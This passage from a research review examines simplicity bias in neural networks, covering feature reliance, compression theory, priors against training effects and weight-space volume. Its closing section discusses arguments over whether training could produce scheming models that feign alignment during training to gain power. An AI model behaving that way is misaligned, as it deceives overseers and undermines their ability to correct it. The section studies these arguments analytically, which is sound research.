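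Less is known about networks with activation functions. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) mentions proofs for two-layer networks on particular kinds of data, but calls staged learning throughout the training of deep networks an open problem. *SGD learning on neural networks* (2023) conjectures that the difficulty of a target depends on its "leap", roughly the largest number of new input variables the network must discover at once, and proves a version for two-layer networks under technical assumptions. The product x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of 3, while the longer formula x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ has a leap of only 1, because each term introduces one new variable. With many irrelevant inputs, SGD should learn the longer formula much faster, so a short description doesn't guarantee that SGD will find a function early.

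### Ignoring features that work

Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, tested what networks do when several features each predict the label. In one artificial dataset, every example has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly on its own. On the first, one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1, so one cut at zero separates them. On each of the other 49, the classes alternate across five slabs, so separating them takes four cuts. Shah and colleagues call a feature simpler if it needs fewer linear pieces to separate the classes.

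To find out which features a trained network used, they scrambled some features by replacing their values in each test example with those from another example chosen at random. They then scored how well the network separated the classes, with 1 for perfect and 0.5 for chance. Scrambling the linear feature lowered the score to 0.5. Scrambling all 49 slab features left it at 1.0 and hardly changed the network's raw outputs. The same kind of network learned the slab features perfectly when the training data didn't include the linear feature, so it had enough capacity and data to use them.

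Shah and colleagues also made images by stacking a handwritten digit on a CIFAR-10 photograph. Every image in one class paired a zero with a car, and every image in the other paired a one with a truck. Four standard image networks scored between 0.50 and 0.52 when the digits were scrambled and 1.00 when the photographs were scrambled. They ignored the photographs, although one of them, GoogLeNet, could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy.

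A simplified version with three slabs suggests why this happens. One class lies on both sides of the other along the slab feature, so its examples push the weight on that feature in opposite directions and their effects nearly cancel. Along the linear feature, all examples push the same way. Shah and colleagues proved that a network with one hidden layer comes to rely on the linear feature in this case, but the paper's NeurIPS meta-review (2020) points out that the proof needs more than e^6400 input dimensions even with an unrealistically large learning rate. The experiments are therefore much better evidence than the theorem.

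If a network uses only one feature, a small change to that feature can reverse its answer, whereas a classifier that used all 50 would still have the other 49. Shah and colleagues suggested that this could explain why ordinary networks fail on slightly altered images or in unfamiliar settings. The meta-reviewer called the writing "overly bold" and said that the paper had no evidence of harm on natural images, where it is unclear what counts as a feature. A NeurIPS reviewer objected that one can always construct a dataset on which a given bias fails.

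These objections are fair for photographs, but they do not affect the narrower conclusion that preferring simple features can make a network less robust. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) argued that this preference can do harm even when the data are balanced and contain no obvious shortcuts, if some groups are harder for the model than others.

### When the simple feature is only partly right

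A defender of the random-parameter account can reply that it does not cover scrambled data, because the theorem linking the prior to generalization applies only when test examples come from the same source as the training examples. On unscrambled test data, the networks that used only the linear feature were perfectly accurate.

This reply does not work for another of Shah and colleagues' experiments. They combined a linear feature that predicted the label correctly for only 95% of examples with 49 seven-slab features that always predicted it correctly. Networks trained on 40,000 examples still relied on the linear feature alone and reached about 95% accuracy on test data from the same source. Networks trained without the linear feature reached 100%. Trying 180 combinations of training settings for each network did not solve the problem.

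The way the networks fitted the training data is also a problem for the account, even though defenders could call the five-point loss a second-order effect, since 95% is far above chance. The linear feature gives the wrong answer for about 2,000 of the 40,000 training examples, yet five of the six networks fitted at least 99.5% of the training labels, so they must have memorized most of the exceptions. A linear rule with nearly 2,000 exceptions takes far longer to describe than a seven-slab rule with none, so a learner that favoured the shortest description of the whole function would have used a slab feature. SGD apparently found the simplest partial solution first and then memorized exceptions to it.

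This is evidence that the bias in training differs from a preference for functions with short descriptions. It does not refute the Bayesian-sampler claim, because nobody knows how often random weights produce a seven-slab function, and random weights can rarely produce a function even if it is simple.

Shah and colleagues tried two common remedies, but neither made the networks use the complex features. The first was to combine the predictions of several networks. When the linear feature was right only 75% of the time, groups of three, five and ten networks stayed at 75% accuracy because their members made the same mistakes. Groups helped when all the features were equally simple, since different networks then relied on different features. The second remedy was adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to cause errors. On the joined images, this raised accuracy on such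 inputs from almost zero to at least 98%, but the networks still did not use the photographs.

### How much data it takes to change features

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a theory of when a network will switch to a more complex feature. They treat learning as a way of compressing the training labels. For N examples, a rule p costs

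L(p) + N × D(p)

bits, where L(p) is the cost of describing the rule and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per label that its imperfect predictions require. A simple rule is cheaper with little data, but its mistakes add up. Suppose a simple rule costs 100 bits plus 0.3 bits per label, while a complex one costs 1,000 bits and predicts as well as possible. The complex rule becomes cheaper after 900/0.3 = 3,000 examples.

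They tested this on coloured MNIST digits, which the network had to sort into small and large numbers. Colour was easier to learn than the digit's shape but predicted the label less reliably. As the training set grew, networks switched from colour to shape. In another version, small watermarks predicted the label even better than shape, but using them meant memorizing many patterns. With enough data, networks switched from shape to watermarks. Across versions of the task, the predicted and observed switching points had a correlation of 0.976, though the observed changes were gradual rather than sudden.

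More data can therefore make a network more robust at first and then less robust, because the watermarks may not predict the label in a new setting. However, the theory does not explain why some features are simpler than others. Marty and colleagues estimate L(p) by training networks on data in which only one feature predicts the label and measuring how quickly they learn it. By this measure, a rule is simple if a network can learn it from few examples, whether because of the prior or the training method.

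This definition may even fit Shah and colleagues' result with the partly predictive feature. The linear rule was effectively no better than chance on one example in ten, so encoding the labels with it takes an extra 0.1 bits per example, or 4,000 bits over the whole training set. Written out as a formula, a seven-slab rule is only slightly longer than a linear one, so an ideal compressor would have switched to the slabs long before the total reached 4,000 bits. But if a network needs many thousands of examples to learn the slabs, they could take more than 4,000 bits on Marty and colleagues' measure, and staying with the linear feature would give the shorter description. Shah and colleagues did not measure how many examples the slabs required.

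### What "simple" means in each study

| Work | A function or feature is simple if | What showed the bias |
|---|---|---|
| Valle Pérez and colleagues | its table of outputs compresses well | randomly drawn weights |
| Rahaman and colleagues | it varies slowly across the inputs | order of learning |
| Nakkiran and colleagues | a linear classifier or shallow network can match it | order of learning |
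| *To Use or not to Use Muon* | it has few components | order of learning |
| Shah and colleagues | few linear pieces separate the classes | features used after training |
| Marty and colleagues | a network learns it from few examples | features used after training |

These definitions often agree, but not always. A sine wave of frequency 50 takes hardly any longer to describe than one of frequency 5, yet networks learn it much later. Evidence for one kind of simplicity bias therefore can't automatically be combined with evidence for another.

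Some of the agreement may also come from the data. *Position: Don't Just "Fix it in Post"* (2026) describes another sense of "simple", in which networks first learn the average of each class, then how pairs of inputs vary together, and later more intricate statistics. It suggests that the bias may really be towards patterns that occur often, which in natural data tend to be simple. Rahaman and colleagues' second run counts somewhat against this, since the network learned slow waves first even when the fast ones were much larger. But a wave's size is different from how often it occurs, so the suggestion remains open.

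### A cause in training or at initialization

These experiments show that training itself could produce simple solutions, so it could explain generalization instead of, or together with, a simplicity bias at initialization. They don't refute that bias, because none of them measures how likely random weights are to compute each function.

The two biases may also be related. Rahaman and colleagues randomly disturbed the weights of trained networks and found that this damaged high frequencies much more than low ones. They concluded that the weight settings needed for high frequencies fill only a small volume, which is similar to the random-parameter claim about complex functions. In the limit of infinite width, the link is exact in one respect, because the neural tangent kernel at initialization determines which functions gradient descent is biased towards learning, as *Neural Networks Learn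 Statistics of Increasing Complexity* (2024) explains.

Shah and colleagues' results are similarly ambiguous. Networks ignored the slab features whether they were trained with SGD or its variants Adam and RMSProp, as one would expect if the cause were the architecture rather than the optimizer. Making the random starting weights ten times larger or smaller made no difference. A starting point that was not random did matter, because networks that had first learned the slab features continued to use them to some extent after the linear feature became available.

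Das, Beneventano and colleagues (2026) give clearer evidence that training has a separate effect in *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* They trained a nine-layer image network on CIFAR-10 from starting weights of different sizes. With SGD at a low learning rate, test accuracy fell from 85.0% with the smallest weights to 58.6% with the largest, although every network fitted more than 99.5% of the training labels. Training for 5,000 epochs (passes through the data) instead of 300 barely changed the gap. The gap was only 4.3 points with Adam, and it disappeared with a well-tuned version of SGD, which reached 94.2% accuracy.

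Das and colleagues present this as a test of whether the bias at initialization survives training. But the size of the weights has little effect on the prior in ReLU networks, and these networks also used batch normalization, which rescales the signals inside the network and cancels most of that effect. The prior over functions was probably almost the same in all these runs, so the 26-point gap must come mainly from training. Peleg and Hein's much smaller tests with large starting weights suggest the same. For the same reason, the disappearance of the gap under well-tuned SGD shows only that the size of the starting weights no longer matters. The prior could still survive training, because the architecture could still favour some functions over others.

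## Do results on small Boolean problems carry over to large networks?

Most of the direct evidence for a simplicity bias at initialization comes from networks with seven binary inputs, which are small enough for researchers to record the output for all 128 possible inputs. Researchers cannot do this for networks that take photographs or text as input.

### What changes with size

A function of 128 binary variables instead of 7 has 2^128 possible inputs, too many to list its output for each one. Researchers therefore identify a function by its outputs on a small sample of inputs, such as 1,000 test images.

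They also have to measure complexity on such a sample. For images, Mingard and colleagues used the critical sample ratio, which estimates how densely the boundaries between classes are packed around the data. This measure correlates well with Lempel-Ziv complexity on Boolean functions. But in the *Supplementary Information* to their 2025 paper, Mingard, Rees and colleagues say that to their knowledge nobody has compared complexity measures in this way on MNIST or CIFAR-10, so a function that is simple on one measure might not be simple on another.

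Another difference is that the posterior includes only functions that fit every training label, whereas language models usually do not fit every label. This is an inference from their task, not a published finding. A sentence can often continue in several ways, so a model that predicts the next word will keep making errors on its training text unless it memorizes the text.

Scherlis and Belrose (2025), in *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, describe a softer posterior that allows for errors. The posterior density of each setting of the weights is proportional to its prior density times e^(−L), where L is the training loss. Functions can then differ in how well they fit as well as in their prior probability, so a bias in the prior no longer carries over unchanged to the posterior.

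### The reviewers' doubts

*Nature Communications* published the anonymous reviews of the 2025 paper and the replies to them as a *Peer Review File*. Reviewer 2 called the network with 7 inputs and 10 layers of 40 units "extremely unrealistic" and said the title should refer only to such networks. The reviewer also thought the image results too weak to support the paper's claims. The doubt about scale is reasonable, although some of the reviewer's other objections were wrong, such as the claim that Boolean functions must have real-valued outputs.

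Mingard and colleagues compared their network to the Ising model, a highly simplified model of magnetism that physicists use because it leaves out details that don't matter to the phenomenon. Their small network can express all 2^128 functions and can easily overfit, so the puzzle of why networks usually don't overfit applies fully to it. They also noted that the infinite-width limit gives very similar posteriors.

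In response to the reviews, the researchers added a Boolean problem with 128 inputs. An ordinary network generalized on simple targets but not on complex ones, while networks with a slightly larger weight scale did not generalize at all. This shows that the pattern holds even with vastly more possible functions. The data are still Boolean, though, and they still chose how complex the targets were.

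Reviewer 3 liked the simplified approach and recommended publication, but asked that the paper give more prominence to the larger experiments. Reviewer 4, whom the editor brought in to assess the disagreement, was instead concerned that theorists might already understand why very wide networks generalize at all, because these networks behave like kernel methods, an older family of learning algorithms with a well-developed theory.

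Mingard and colleagues replied that kernel theory can calculate the error on a given task but does not explain why networks suit the tasks people give them. A kernel method generalizes well when a few of the patterns it favours most are enough to describe the target. They argued that explaining why this happens also requires considering the functions the network could have learned but didn't. They acknowledged trying and failing to extend their own explanation to continuous functions. Reviewer 4 accepted the revised paper, and Reviewer 2 did not change position.

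### Tests on image data

Mingard and colleagues trained fully connected tanh networks, with 200 units per hidden layer, on 1,000 MNIST images or 5,000 CIFAR-10 images until they classified every training image correctly. Test error rose with the weight scale and with depth, both of which push tanh networks towards the chaotic regime.

They also measured the prior by drawing random weights 20,000 times for 10-layer networks and computing the critical sample ratio on 1,000 MNIST images. Raising the weight scale from 1 to 2 made complex functions much more likely. When they made the target more complex by corrupting 25% or 50% of the training labels, the network with the stronger simplicity bias lost some of its advantage, as it had on complex Boolean targets.

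In these tests, the prior and the trained networks both changed in the expected direction. The evidence for a link between them is weaker than in the Boolean case, where Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of trained networks from the prior and the data. They couldn't do that calculation for the image networks, which were too big, so they argued from the similarity of the results.

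A large weight scale could therefore have harmed training in a way unrelated to the prior. In the replies to Reviewer 4, for example, larger weights made ReLU networks generalize worse when trained with squared error, even though the weight scale hardly affects the prior in these networks. ReLU networks still did well with cross-entropy, the loss used in the image tests. This makes the alternative explanation less likely for the image tests but does not rule it out for tanh networks.

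### Random networks of other designs

Teney, Nicolicioiu and colleagues (2024), in *Neural Redshift*, tested the prior by studying networks with random weights and found that these tend to compute very simple functions. They also found that the strength of this bias depends on components such as the activation function, residual connections (which let signals skip layers) and layer normalization (which rescales signals within a layer). According to Chang, Wang and Sun (2025), in *A Modern Look at Simplicity Bias in Image Classification Tasks*, Teney and colleagues measured complexity by applying Fourier analysis to the network's outputs on evenly spaced inputs.

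This finding extends the claim about random weights beyond Boolean functions. As with the tanh results, the bias comes from particular design choices, and other choices can weaken it. However, evenly spaced inputs are practical only with few input dimensions, and Chang and colleagues note that researchers had applied existing measures mainly to simple models. The finding also does not show how much of the bias remains after training.

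### How much weight space a trained network fills

Scherlis and Belrose estimated the probability that random weights would give almost the same behaviour as a trained network. From the trained weights, they moved in a random direction until the network's predictions had changed by a small fixed amount. They repeated this in many directions and used the distances to estimate how much of the initial weight distribution lies in the surrounding region.

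Such regions are much longer in some directions than in others. Random directions mostly miss the long ones, so the simple estimate is far too low. Scherlis and Belrose reduced this error by favouring the directions in which the network's behaviour changes least, using information the optimizer already stores. However, they could not determine how close their estimates were to the true values.

They measured three kinds of network: one with 4,810 weights trained on small images of digits, a version of the image network ConvNeXt with 3.4 million weights trained on CIFAR-10, and Pythia 31M, a small language model. They estimated the probability for Pythia at about one in 10^360,000,000.

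Such a small number does not refute the volume hypothesis, because any precisely specified behaviour of a large network is extremely improbable. The relevant comparison is between networks that fit the training data equally well. Scherlis and Belrose made this comparison with ConvNeXt by training a "poisoned" version that was rewarded for doing badly on a separate set of images. It still fitted its training data, but it generalized worse and ended up in a smaller region than the normal network. Its region was the larger one for much of training and became smaller after about 30,000 steps, around the time its performance on held-out images became much worse.

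This comparison supports the idea that networks that generalize well fill more of weight space, in a network far larger than those used on Boolean problems, but it covers only one architecture and one dataset. The Pythia experiments measured how the region of weight space shrank during training but did not compare language models that generalized well with ones that generalized badly.

The study measures the prior around trained networks, not how often SGD reaches each region. Scherlis and Belrose call the strong claim that training samples from the Bayesian posterior "likely false" for real networks. They prefer a weaker version, in which training reaches each low-loss region in proportion to its prior volume but does not sample evenly within it. To test this, they suggest measuring how many starting points lead to a given behaviour after training.

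### When a stronger bias helps or hurts

If real tasks vary in complexity, one fixed bias is unlikely to suit them all. In 2025 follow-up work, Teney and colleagues varied the bias by learning new activation functions, some of which favoured complex functions over simple ones. Chang and colleagues report that a bias towards simplicity helped on image tasks, but a different strength of bias was best for other tasks. These results come from trained networks, and a new activation function changes both the prior and the course of training, so the results cannot separate their effects.

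Chang and colleagues asked the same question about CLIP, a family of models that OpenAI trained to match images with text. They made the activation function smoother in two convolutional networks, ResNet-50 and ResNet-101, and rescaled the layer normalization in a vision transformer. They measured simplicity bias by dividing the model's sensitivity to low-frequency parts of an image by its sensitivity to high-frequency parts. In ResNet-50, after further training on CIFAR-10, smoothing raised this ratio from 1.59 to 2.42. A measure adapted from Teney and colleagues' 2025 work hardly changed, so whether one large model is simpler than another can depend on the measure.

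On CIFAR-10 and two related test sets, moderate smoothing raised ResNet-50's average accuracy from 90.7% to 92.1%. On iWildCam, a collection of wildlife photographs, both ResNets did best with only slight smoothing, and the vision transformer did best with a weakened bias. A stronger bias also made the models more vulnerable to attacks that make small, deliberate changes to images. The smoothing that had helped ResNet-50 on CIFAR-10 lowered its accuracy under a standard attack of this kind from 41.2% to 26.6%.

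These results all concern trained models, and Chang and colleagues did not measure the functions that random weights produce. The gains on ordinary images were only a few points. Defenders of the random-parameter account would treat these gains as second-order effects, and they take the same view of Shah and colleagues' finding that networks can ignore useful complex features. The CLIP results show that a preference for low frequencies can matter in large image models, but not where that preference comes from.

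### Two architectures on noisy parity

In *Sometimes less is more*, Paren (2026) compared multilayer perceptrons, which pass the whole input through fully connected layers, with transformers, the architecture behind most language models. Both had to learn parity, where the label depends on whether an odd number of selected bits are 1. Half the input bits are selected, and the network has to discover which ones. In the noisy version, some labels are wrong.

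Parity has a short description, but flipping any bit included in the parity changes the answer, so a network cannot learn it by giving similar inputs similar labels. With 16 bits there are 65,536 possible inputs, and both architectures learned the rule perfectly from 8,000 examples. At least 2^57,536 functions fit those examples, so Breiman's puzzle applies to transformers too.

With ten times more data, the perceptron reliably learned parity on 22 bits, but the transformer got worse when the number of training steps stayed at 10,000. On 18 bits with 80,000 examples, the transformer's accuracy on the training data was only 50.6%, so it had failed to fit the data at all. When Paren increased the number of steps in proportion to the data, the transformer learned parity on up to 20 bits. It was less affected by wrong labels than the perceptron, which tended to memorize them, but it had more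 trouble as the number of bits grew.

Paren attributes the pattern to a stronger simplicity bias in transformers. The experiment tests only trained networks, and other differences could also contribute. At the same width setting, the transformer had about 35 times as many weights, and it used a different learning rate and extra regularization. The usual posterior does not apply where the transformer failed to fit its training data. In those cases, the result shows how slowly it learned, not which functions it is biased towards among those that fit.

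### How long training keeps the influence of its starting point

The Boolean bias matters in large networks only if it survives training. Das and colleagues found that the size of the starting weights strongly affected accuracy under slow SGD but not under a well-tuned version. They propose that how long this influence lasts depends on the accumulated effect of regularization, meaning anything in training that pushes the weights towards particular solutions, rather than on the number of passes through the data.

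For plain SGD, the total is the squared learning rate divided by the batch size, summed over all steps. With a batch size of 128 and a low learning rate, it was only about 0.0007 after 300 passes and 0.012 after 5,000, and the gap in accuracy stayed at about 26 points. With a batch size of 16 and a learning rate ten times higher, the total reached 4.7 and the gap fell to 9.7 points. For weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, the total is the decay strength times the learning rate, summed over all steps. A total of 0.94 left a gap of 17.4 points, while a total of 4.7 reduced it to less than one point.

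Das and colleagues conclude that the Occam's razor that matters in practice comes from regularization during training, not from the parameter-function map. But their experiment changed the size of the starting weights, which probably left the prior almost unchanged, so it tests trained networks but not how they relate to the prior. They studied only image networks on CIFAR-10 and name language models as one of the most pressing cases to test next.

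### Use in arguments about scheming

Results on simplicity and random sampling also appear in a debate about whether training could produce scheming models, which pretend to be aligned during training so that they can gain power. Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses the argument that many goals could lead a model to scheme, so training could pick a very simple goal, whereas models that do not scheme need more specific ones. The argument depends on training favouring simple algorithms.

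Carlsmith cites Mingard's work as possible evidence for this step, but says he has not investigated it in depth. For the evidence to apply, random weights would have to favour simple functions in large models, and SGD would have to find each function about as often as random sampling does. Simplicity in a model's outputs would also have to correspond to simplicity in its goals. The reason Carlsmith finds most compelling, that a simpler algorithm leaves more parameters free for other uses, does not depend on these conditions.

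The account also affects how much a small difference in simplicity matters. Carlsmith estimates that a simpler goal might use at most about 50 fewer parameters out of a trillion, which he considers very small. If each parameter corresponded to one bit of complexity, and P(f) fell as 2^(−K) in a model that large, the 50-bit difference could make the simpler function about 10^15 times as likely.

The 2024 essay *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* criticizes a related argument, that training will probably produce schemers because there are more possible schemers than non-schemers. The essay replies that the same reasoning would predict overfitting, since far more functions overfit than generalize, yet trained networks do generalize. This reply relies only on the observation that large networks generalize, whatever the reason.

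A later step in the essay relies on networks having a bias towards low-frequency functions, which would count against scheming because a schemer would have to change its behaviour sharply in response to subtle cues. This step works only if large language models have that bias for those particular cues. It is uncertain whether they do, because the layout of the inputs can make a rapidly varying pattern easy to learn, as Rahaman and colleagues showed in an experiment with flower-shaped data.
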